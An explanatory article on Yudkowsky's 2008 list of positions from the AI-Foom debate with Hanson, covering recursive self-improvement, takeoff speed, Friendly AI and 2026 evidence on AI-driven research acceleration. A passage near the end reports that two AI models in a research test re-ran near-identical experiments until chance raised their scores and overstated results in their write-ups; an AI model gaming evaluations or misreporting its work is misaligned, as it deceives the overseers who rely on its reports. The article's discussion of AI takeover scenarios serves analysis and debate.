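# Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why": the positions he listed at the close of the 2008 AI-Foom debate

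## The 2008 debate and how the list came to be written

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* on 11 December 2008. In fourteen bullet points, and almost without argument, he set out his beliefs about AI systems that improve themselves and how people might make such a system safe. The post came near the end of a month-long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI could improve itself quickly enough to outgrow the rest of the world.

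The debate ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared. According to its *About* page, the blog began in November 2006 as a group project on how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. It had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009, soon after the debate, Yudkowsky left for a sister blog, Less Wrong.

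Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, so he was familiar with AI. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) lists as his affiliation. The institute was founded in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

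MIRI later published the exchange as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints the posts with a selection of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comments and guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The list is chapter 54. The ebook text has some small revisions. For example, the list has "Less Wrong sequences" where the web copy has "Overcoming Bias sequences". At least one date also looks wrong, because the ebook dates Hanson's *AI Go Foom* to 10 November, but he quotes in it from a post of 18 November. Neither point affects the meaning of the fourteen bullets.

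### What the two men disputed

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform growth. In *Setting the Stage*, on 18 November, Hanson listed the points he thought they agreed on: the impact and risk of machine intelligence would be almost unprecedented, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. He saw history as long periods of steady growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate when animal brains, humans, farming and industry arrived. He thought the next jump could leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, compared with a current doubling time that Yudkowsky put at sixteen years.

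Hanson and Yudkowsky differed on how fast the change would be and, above all, on how local. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. The second figure is only Hanson's lower bound for Yudkowsky's view, but it suggests that the gap between them could matter even if Yudkowsky was not nearly certain. Years later, in *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described the claim he rejected as being that a cheap and unnoticed AI could become able to take over the world in, for example, a weekend. Yudkowsky claimed less than that in his list, where he wrote that a rise lasting two years would serve his argument as well.

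Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November with a parable. A company called UberTool finds a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built tools to help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds should escape the same limit.

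Yudkowsky thought the comparison overlooked how little Engelbart's gains improved the people making them. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a June 2008 post that became part of the debate, he argued that evolution and science had both accumulated improvements while what produced them barely changed. Scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the brains making them have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no such fixed part.

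Yudkowsky credited the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

The two also disagreed about what counts as a good reason. Hanson trusted abstractions that economists had tested over decades on many cases of growth, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had devised himself. Yudkowsky answered that a trend is only as reliable as its causes. Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, had depended on human engineers thinking at human speed, so he thought nobody should extend it past the point where much faster minds do the engineering.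 He preferred what he called the weak inside view for events without precedent, which meant picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson's method could miss a cause that was absent from past cases. But Yudkowsky had fewer chances to discover that he was wrong, which is probably why Hanson kept asking him for the argument in a form that other specialists could check.

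### The terms

FOOM, or hard takeoff, means a very large rise in an AI's capability that is fast by human standards and driven by the AI improving itself. The underlying process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Self-improvement does not always continue, however. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, can speed up its own code, but running it on itself repeatedly does not keep making it faster. This is why Yudkowsky specified in his second bullet that the AI must be able to improve itself "sustainably, strongly".

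Growth is local when it happens inside one AI or one project rather than across a whole economy of AIs and firms. Hanson could easily imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project leaving all the others behind.

Architecture is the basic design of a mind, which determines how it learns and reasons. Hanson defined it as a system's most important and least modular features. Content is the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill that accumulate within that design. An em, or whole-brain emulation, is software that reproduces a particular human brain from a scan. Hanson expected ems to arrive in roughly two to six decades, before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first.

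Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose final values are good for humanity and stay so as it changes itself. An unFriendly AI lacks such values, whether or not anybody meant harm. In mid-November, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that his term referred to values and behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or give them orders. Hanson reworded his post in response.

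### The last posts

On 7 December Hanson published *Wrapping Up*, in which he complained that the discussion had taken more time than he had planned and named locality as the real sticking point. Yudkowsky answered on 8 December with *True Sources of Disagreement*, his guess at why they kept failing to persuade each other. He wrote that he too felt "burned on this conversation" but owed it at least two more posts.

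Hanson's *Two Visions of Heritage*, published on 9 December, contrasted his picture of the future with the one he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small team of geniuses creates an all-powerful AI. Yudkowsky commented on the post that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Hanson replied that he would correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out.

On 10 December Hanson posted *What Core Argument?*, where he wrote that there was not much of a core argument to go back to. Yudkowsky's list of fourteen assertions without reasons appeared on 11 December, so Hanson's post cannot have been a retort to it, although the title sounds like one. Yudkowsky headed the list as a reply to a different post, *Two Visions of Heritage*, and it makes most sense as the correction that Hanson had offered to accept.

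Hanson responded directly to the list in the comments below it. He argued that even a very indirect way of choosing an AI's values is still somebody's choice, which others might treat as an act of war, and that a FOOM lasting two years might give the world a year to destroy the AI. He did not address the bullets on the nature of intelligence, although that had been the central subject of *Wrapping Up*. Yudkowsky's follow-up post on 15 December, *Not Taking Over the World*, addressed the charge that he wanted to do so. The dispute continued after they stopped sharing a blog, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

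### The fourteen bullets

Yudkowsky wrote that making the list went against his grain. He gave his positions "without justifying them" because, as he saw it, the two could only discuss justification once they had the positions straight. He also left out many disclaimers, to keep the points short enough to remember. In paraphrase, they are:

| Bullet | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficiency | A well-designed mind needs much less data and computation than a human does. |
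| 2 | Self-improvement | Past a certain point an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, and its capability rises vastly. |
| 3 | Speed | If a FOOM happens, it will probably be fast by human standards. |
| 4 | Friendly AI | The default outcome is an unFriendly AI, the work of researchers with shallow insights. |
| 5 | Friendly AI | The desired outcome is an AI that provably keeps its values through every change it makes to itself. |
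| 6 | Friendly AI | Its programmers do not fill it with a collection of their own favourite ideas. |
| 7 | Friendly AI | They do not directly give it their personal values either. |
| 8 | Friendly AI | Its values come from what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. |
| 9 | Friendly AI | Yudkowsky hopes for a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then withdraws, but he may not program that hope into it. |
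| 10 | Friendly AI | It is unfair to call the result "a God to rule over us all". |
| 11 | Friendly AI | The task is technically very hard, and testing alone cannot guarantee success. |
| 12 | Friendly AI | What marks out responsible researchers is knowing that one mistake could be fatal; good intentions are cheap. |
| 13 | Intelligence | Intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not a store of things already known. |
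| 14 | Intelligence | Intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insights. |

Nine of the fourteen bullets concern Friendly AI. That is a large share given that Hanson had mostly pressed for evidence about growth, but it makes sense as a reply to *Two Visions of Heritage*, where Hanson had described Yudkowsky's aims as well as his forecast. The nine also contain fewer than nine separate claims, since bullet 7 restates bullet 6 in a single sentence, bullet 9 is largely autobiography, and bullet 10 is a complaint about Hanson's wording. The forecast depends on the other five bullets. If they are wrong, the rest lose much of their urgency, but not all of it, because Yudkowsky had said in a comment on an earlier post that he feared even a FOOM spread across many AIs, which might agree among themselves to cut humans out.

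Although the list gives no arguments, its bullets can still be checked for whether they are clear enough to be wrong. Bullet 3 is fairly clear because Yudkowsky attached numbers to it. The "vast increase in capability" in bullet 2 has no unit, and "deep insights" in bullet 14 has no test for what counts as deep. The bullets can also be checked against each other. Bullet 9 describes a programmer's private vision of a good future, but it doesn't breach bullets 6 and 7, because Yudkowsky adds that those rules bar him from building it in.

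Yudkowsky linked to supporting arguments very unevenly. Several of the bullets on Friendly AI link to earlier essays or to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. The ebook prints link addresses at the foot of each page, and the page with bullets 2, 3 and 4 has none. For the claims about self-improvement and speed, a reader has to go back to the debate itself. Bullet 14 has even less support, since Yudkowsky admitted in it that he had not yet said much about the point on the blog. The list therefore gives the least support for its claims about the power of architecture, where Hanson had located the disagreement.

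Later evidence can help assess some of the positions that Yudkowsky listed without arguments. In bullet 13 he dismissed Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering huge numbers of facts by hand, and the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds him obviously right about it. One reader commented under the retrospective that it would be reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the other questions, since the events in dispute had not yet happened.

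That advice is somewhat out of date, at least for bullet 2. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR also estimated that AI help with writing code accounted for 80% of the speed-up. It considered the figures substantially uncertain, and Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Even so, people now try to measure a loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. But the estimate covers a company full of human researchers using AI, while Yudkowsky's bullet is about an AI that improves itself.

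## Self-improvement, its speed, and Hanson's "What Core Argument?"

### The threshold

In his second bullet, Yudkowsky says that once an AI can improve itself strongly and keep doing so, many of its abilities grow at once until its capability comes close to the limit of its current hardware. The AI does not need more computers for this, because it gets more out of the ones it has.

Yudkowsky did not say where the starting point lies, but he put its upper bound at a mind slightly beyond the human level that could write its own textbooks on AI theory. Such an AI would understand everything that had gone into its design, including its programmers' ideas, so it could improve all of it. He thought the rise would probably begin considerably earlier. The bullet is hard to refute for now, because an AI that does not take off may not have reached the starting point. But if an AI could write those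 textbooks and no vast increase followed, Yudkowsky would have been wrong.

In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader Yudkowsky addressed as Tim objected that an AI might be able to improve only some parts of itself. For example, a program that learns to speed up loops, or repeated sections of code, can apply the trick everywhere and then have nothing left to gain. Tim had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganise code automatically, and had seen machines get better at modifying programs through thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sudden jump. Yudkowsky replied that he had already made the point about loops when he used compilers to explain recursion. Another reader replied that people had written the code for all those tiny steps, and that progress might look different if machines wrote it faster than people could. That seems right, so the history of programming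 tools cannot settle whether an AI's self-improvement would be gradual.

Tim also complained that Yudkowsky had "quietly" edited the bullet to remove the point Tim was criticising. Tim's quotation of the bullet lacks the words "sustainably, strongly", which appear in both the web copy and the ebook. This fits his complaint, although he could have left the words out himself. Without them, the bullet would also cover ordinary compilers.

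Another reader described the threshold with the number k, which physicists use for nuclear chain reactions. Here k is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. The process sustains itself if k is above 1, but below that it only multiplies human progress by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. The reader suspected that k might stay between 0.3 and 1 for decades, in which case AI could greatly speed up AI research without a FOOM.

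### Hanson's objections

In *What Core Argument?* Hanson tried to quantify the growth Yudkowsky expected. He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that a single AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings". Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to sixty-six doublings, so the AI's capability would have to double about every two and a half hours.

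Hanson explained in a comment that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic product. He reasoned that the world holds roughly 10^10 humans, so an AI able to take it over must have about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one human, and that it presumably starts far below one human. Yudkowsky did not recognise the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He expected some number of years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology (machines that can build things from individual molecules), and more after that. Twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded right to him only for the last stage, once the AI had nanotechnology.

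Hanson's other objections do not depend on the number. He wrote that such growth was far beyond what most AI researchers, growth economists or other specialists would estimate, and beyond what the usual historical trends suggested. Yudkowsky did not directly answer the point about specialists, but on the same day he argued in *The Mechanics of Disagreement* (2008) that another person's belief is evidence only to the extent that one trusts how that person has handled the evidence. He thought arguments about whom to trust tend to trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise". Hanson was asking for more trust in specialists than Yudkowsky was willing to give, and neither could show who was right.

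They also disagreed about which past events to use as comparisons. Yudkowsky wanted to include the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept those cases. Each happened once, under conditions very unlike a software project, so they are a weak basis for a forecast. Hanson's own cases have a different weakness, because human brains did the innovating in all of them and those brains hardly changed.

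Hanson's most important objection was about diminishing returns. In an economy, he wrote, dozens of factors change together and many speed each other up, yet the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other can produce growth that accelerates to infinity. A real FOOM would require a feedback loop much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

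Yudkowsky replied that returns may diminish at some point, but not on the way up to human intelligence. He expected them to hold up for some time beyond that level, because he saw nothing special about it and many visible flaws in human thinking. Hanson could not see how visible flaws showed this. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could pass the human level just by correcting those flaws. He thought scientists spend so much of their thinking on false leads and silly ideas, rather than key insights, that avoiding these alone would give a speed-up of at least three orders of magnitude.

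Hanson's last reply was that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. I. J. Good and Yudkowsky may both be right that minds far better than ours are possible, but as the bumper example shows, knowing that something could be better doesn't mean knowing how to build it. Yudkowsky's estimate of three orders of magnitude also depends on a better mind being able to recognise most false leads before following them, but often the only way to find out that an idea is wrong is to try it. His argument shows that there is room for improvement above the human level, but gives little indication of how much work it would take to get there.

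### The growth equation

Yudkowsky had given a mathematical version of his view in *True Sources of Disagreement*, with the equation

dy/dt = e^y

where t is time and y is the level the system has reached. The higher the level, the faster it rises. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting level, and y goes to infinity when t reaches C. Starting from y = 0, the first unit of progress takes 0.63 units of time, the next takes 0.23, and the one after that takes 0.09. Nothing real becomes infinite, of course, and in bullet 2 the hardware sets the limit.

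A small change to the equation shows what the dispute turns on. This version is only an illustration, which neither man proposed. Suppose that y is the logarithm of capability, and that new improvements get harder to find as capability rises. Let d be the share of each gain in research ability that this growing difficulty cancels:

dy/dt = e^((1 − d)y)

With d = 0 this is Yudkowsky's equation. With d = 0.9 capability still goes to infinity, but it takes ten times as long. At d = 1 capability grows exponentially, as Hanson said economies usually do. Above 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. So Yudkowsky can accept diminishing returns, as long as they diminish slowly enough that d stays below 1 for long enough. Hanson can accept that AIs will improve AIs, since a real feedback loop with d at or above 1 produces no explosion. Neither *What Core Argument?* nor the comments below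 it give a way to measure d.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing argument in a long 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argued from the evolution of human ancestors that the returns on better brains had not fallen steeply up to the human level, and he proposed building formal growth models and checking them against history. This was much closer to what Hanson had asked for. But Yudkowsky presented it largely as a research programme, and his evolutionary evidence came from brains improved by natural selection rather than minds improving themselves.

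### How fast is fast?

The equation has no unit of time, so the same curve could describe a rise lasting a week or a thousand years. Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate argument for the speed in bullet 3.

Yudkowsky measured time in serial operations, computing steps done one after another. A 2 GHz processor performs two billion of these a second, which comes to about 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and just under 10^19 in a century. Adding processors does not change these figures, because they run in parallel. He called the range from a week to a century "a narrow window", since it covers only about four orders of magnitude.

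Yudkowsky based this on what he called an antiprediction, the subject of a post on 9 December. An antiprediction sounds like a bold forecast but mostly expresses ignorance. Someone who has no idea whether a process takes nanoseconds or millions of years, and who spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, should doubt that it will take between one and three years. On this view, expecting an AI's rise to happen on a human timescale is the bold claim. Yudkowsky remarked that a week is really 10^49 Planck intervals, which are extremely short units of time used in physics. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who hears how vast the universe is and agrees to give up her liver.

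The antiprediction is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the endpoints chosen for the range of possible times, and nobody knows how to choose them. Suppose the range runs from half a second to 160 million years, with probability spread evenly over those sixteen orders of magnitude. The window from a week to a century then gets about a quarter of the probability, and the rest divides equally between faster and slower. Yudkowsky can set aside the very slow cases, because human researchers would overtake an AI that needed centuries, and bullet 3 covers only a FOOM that happens at all. That leaves about a 60% chance of a rise shorter than a week. But if the shortest possible time is an hour instead of half a second, the chance falls below 40%.

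One reader asked why the same reasoning did not predict that no AI would FOOM. Yudkowsky called this a reasonable question and referred to his posts on cascades and recursion, so the antiprediction only helps someone who already accepts the causal argument.

Spreading probability evenly also makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the process, and people now know a fair amount. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. A single run of that length is over 10^16 serial operations, already inside Yudkowsky's window, and new chips take longer still. At the 2011 rematch, Yudkowsky argued for expecting more speed because a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred. At a million times human speed, an AI would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. But thinking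 faster about an experiment does not finish it sooner, and most experiments on AI are long computations. A FOOM within a week therefore seems to require an AI that can learn from much smaller experiments, which makes bullet 3 depend on the efficiency Yudkowsky claimed in bullet 1.

The two-year FOOM that Yudkowsky was also willing to accept lies in the middle of the window he had called narrow. This fallback brings his forecast surprisingly close to Hanson's, at least on speed:

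| Scenario | Growth | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky | 20 orders of magnitude in a week | 2.5 hours |
| Yudkowsky's range up to nanotechnology, if it took a week | 2 to 6 orders of magnitude | 8 to 25 hours |
| The same range, if it took two years | 2 to 6 orders of magnitude | 5 to 16 weeks |
| Hanson's forecast for the world economy after the next jump | Steady growth | 1 week to 1 month |
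| The world economy in 2008, by Hanson's figure | Steady growth | About 15 years |

The comparison is rough because Hanson was measuring something like economic product, while Yudkowsky was measuring the improvement of an AI. Still, the slowest FOOM that Yudkowsky accepted has a longer doubling time than the economy Hanson expected. In 2011 Hanson again said that growth could well become much faster, but with all parts of the world economy working together and sharing what they learned.

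The fallback also gives other people time to respond, which was Hanson's point when he commented about having a year to destroy a visible AI. Yudkowsky replied that he was still talking about a local FOOM, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". One reader asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's goals. Another pointed to Apple and hedge funds as organisations that keep secrets fairly well.

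How much warning people would get depends on the shape of the curve. A later reader suggested that an AI on an accelerating path would look unimpressive for most of its rise, and Yudkowsky's equation supports this. If y is again the logarithm of capability, an AI on course to reach the limit in two years has only doubled its capability after one. With a month left it has reached 24 times its starting level, and with a day left 730 times. If it instead grew at a steady exponential rate, gaining six orders of magnitude over the two years, it would be a thousand times more capable after the first year. Hanson's year of warning is plausible for the kind of growth he expected, but much less so for Yudkowsky's.

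### Evidence from 2026

At the 2011 rematch Hanson also argued that people had owned computers for decades without much effect on economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like the algorithm in a human head. Computers now do a measurable share of the research that improves AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

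The best evidence on whether this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

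*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Hanson would expect some, so this is evidence against his view. The evidence is weak, because METR was not confident in this finding and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

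Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks almost the same question the debate left open: whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate even when computing power stays fixed. He divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The METR findings made him think the first step is much stronger than he had believed and the other two somewhat stronger. The middle step remains the most doubtful, because researchers need computing power for experiments and extra workers may have to wait for it. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the extreme view that extra research work barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but it does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress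 but "could still go either way".

AI plays a smaller part in some other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because the same advance in training reached it later.

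A similar problem affects the data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly thirteen of its models predict code they have not seen. This error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. gw thinks ordinary causes could account for most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the gains from two years of human research and from the delayed scaling may then have arrived together. Yudkowsky's view would lead one to expect a sudden acceleration like this, but it could also occur if a company were catching up.

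Direct tests of whether AI can do the research alone are less favourable to Yudkowsky. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the paper scored higher but did not match the human method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents do well on research tasks where success is easy to check, but that much of AI research is not like that.

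An AI that cannot match one paper is far from writing the field's textbooks, so bullet 2's upper bound remains untested. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. The failures also show why a speed-up at Anthropic is not yet Yudkowsky's cascade, since people there still supply much of what the models lack. A 1.7-times speed-up from AI would correspond very roughly to a k of 0.4.

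In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived that figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speed-up a less than 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. This weakens Hanson's appeal to specialist opinion, although these forecasters were already more inclined than most to expect an intelligence explosion. Davidson is less convinced, and Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise and that experiments are the best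 way to improve it. Even the faster forecasts describe a rise over months or years, which fits Yudkowsky's two-year fallback much better than a FOOM in a week.

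## Architecture, knowledge and whether one project could pull ahead

To outgrow everyone else, a project needs an advantage that others cannot quickly get. AI that speeds up its research may not be enough, because rivals may use similar AI or copy its methods. Yudkowsky thought the advantage would be a better design for a mind (bullets 1, 13 and 14).

### What a well-designed mind needs

In bullet 1 Yudkowsky claims that a well-designed mind could do more than a human while using less sensory data and fewer computing operations. It would still need some data, but a few programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from a huge pool of electronic data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996.

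In bullet 13, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to learn many things, not knowing many things. He thought early AI researchers had concentrated on facts because people find it easier to recite what they know than to describe how they learn. In bullet 14, he says that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He counts some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings. His main example of a deep insight is the Bayes net.

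A Bayes net is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing depends directly on another. Each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the things it depends on. For thirty yes-or-no facts, a complete probability table would need about a billion numbers, but a Bayes net in which each fact depends on at most two others needs no more than 120. A program with so few numbers to estimate can learn from much less data, which is the kind of saving bullet 1 requires. Still, the most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and Bayes nets play little part in them, so an insight can be deep without leading to a powerful AI.

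If a few such insights are enough, a small team could find them, keep them secret and let its AI learn everything else from data anyone can get. The team would have little need to trade with other projects. This is how the three bullets support the claim that a FOOM would be local, although they don't cover how long the team could keep its secret.

### Hanson's alternative

In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson (2008) described a large community of AI developers with real customers. They would mostly follow common standards and share content, and their AIs would improve mainly by accumulating more and better content. A project working alone would miss most of the improvements.

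Hanson suspected that the whole dispute came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly people can find insights into it. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which makes the system twice as effective and so just able to find the next one. Together they multiply its effectiveness by

2^20 = 1,048,576

or about a million. Hanson called this "nowhere near enough", so he thought Yudkowsky needed many more insights or much stronger ones.

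Whether a factor of a million is enough depends on the goal. Hanson had in mind more than twenty orders of magnitude, but Yudkowsky's range up to nanotechnology was two to six, and a million is six. By Yudkowsky's measure, Hanson's example could succeed, but the AI stalls if any one insight fails to lead to the next. If each of the twenty steps had a 95% chance of working, the whole series would have only a 36% chance.

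Hanson's main objection was that he had not seen such a series in AI research. He had seen countless variations on a few recycled architectures, in systems that lacked content because academics had little incentive to collect it. The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk asking how much of the AI problem came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Hanson took the paragraphs that followed as an answer to that question, but Yudkowsky said they were unrelated and that he had only been describing his day. So the 2008 debate ended without Yudkowsky giving his reasons on the point that Hanson considered decisive.

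### Cyc

Before starting Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but soon ran out of improvements. He concluded that it had known too little, so with Cyc he wanted to enter enough knowledge by hand for a program to start reading and learning for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought.

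Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it can still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc would be able to do little more than check some simple logic.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Its owner now advertises 25 million axioms, and the leading AI systems don't need them. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had predicted AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models that could use ordinary writing came first. Language models do, however, contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, learned from text. Hanson liked Cyc because a capable AI has to know a great deal, and that reason has held up much better than Cyc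 itself.

### How many insights?

At the live debate at Jane Street Capital in 2011, Yudkowsky finally estimated how many more insights AI needed. He guessed about ten ("Definitely not one. Not a thousand."), each as big as the work on probability and causes by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayes nets. He based the guess on what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained and what it left open. Each of the ten insights would have to quadruple effectiveness to reach Hanson's factor of a million.

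Yudkowsky also argued that the design of the brain cannot be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, he took at least 90% of it to be junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body. This limits how long the recipe for a brain can be, but a short recipe can still be very hard to find, and evolution took billions of years to find this one.

Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is good because of thousands of small things. He argued that a new city in the desert with a better street plan would attract few people. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a single machine with a function. His best evidence was the chimpanzee, whose brain has almost the same areas as ours but a quarter of the volume. Nobody has raised a chimpanzee to be a scientist, so he concluded that a small change in architecture had made an enormous difference. Hanson's explanation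 was that language let humans accumulate culture. These accounts are compatible, since a change in the brain may have made culture possible. Hanson granted that something had changed, but asked how many more changes like that were left to find.

Yudkowsky replied that one or two insights might be enough for an AI to pull ahead. An audience member pointed out that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of connected knowledge. Hanson answered that if only one idea matters, there is more likely to be a time when one team has it and the others don't, whereas nobody gets far ahead if each team has thirty small insights that the others lack. Both points seem right, and together they mean that a decisive insight gives a large lead that may not last. Yudkowsky joked that his institute would keep its best insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs.

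Hanson did accept one possible route to a local takeoff, through brain emulations, or ems. An em does not work at all until it is finished, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a team completed the last step, the team could suddenly run a great many fast copies. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely, and he doubted that AI research had a similar threshold.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said this probably revealed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

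### The 2023 review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the debate against fifteen years of events. To avoid cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the ebook, which includes the 2011 debate and later summaries, and considered only predictions about which there was already strong evidence. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

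| Yudkowsky's position | Who did better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Modern AI has no use for Cyc's facts |
| AI will come before ems | Yudkowsky, slightly | Ems look as distant as in 2008, but both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Most AI uses similar neural networks, and developers reuse parts of trained ones |
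| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | A better basic design helps with speech, images and text alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Computing power for training doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020 and drove most of the progress |
| Human content matters little compared with architecture | Unclear | Game-playing AI and language models point in opposite directions |

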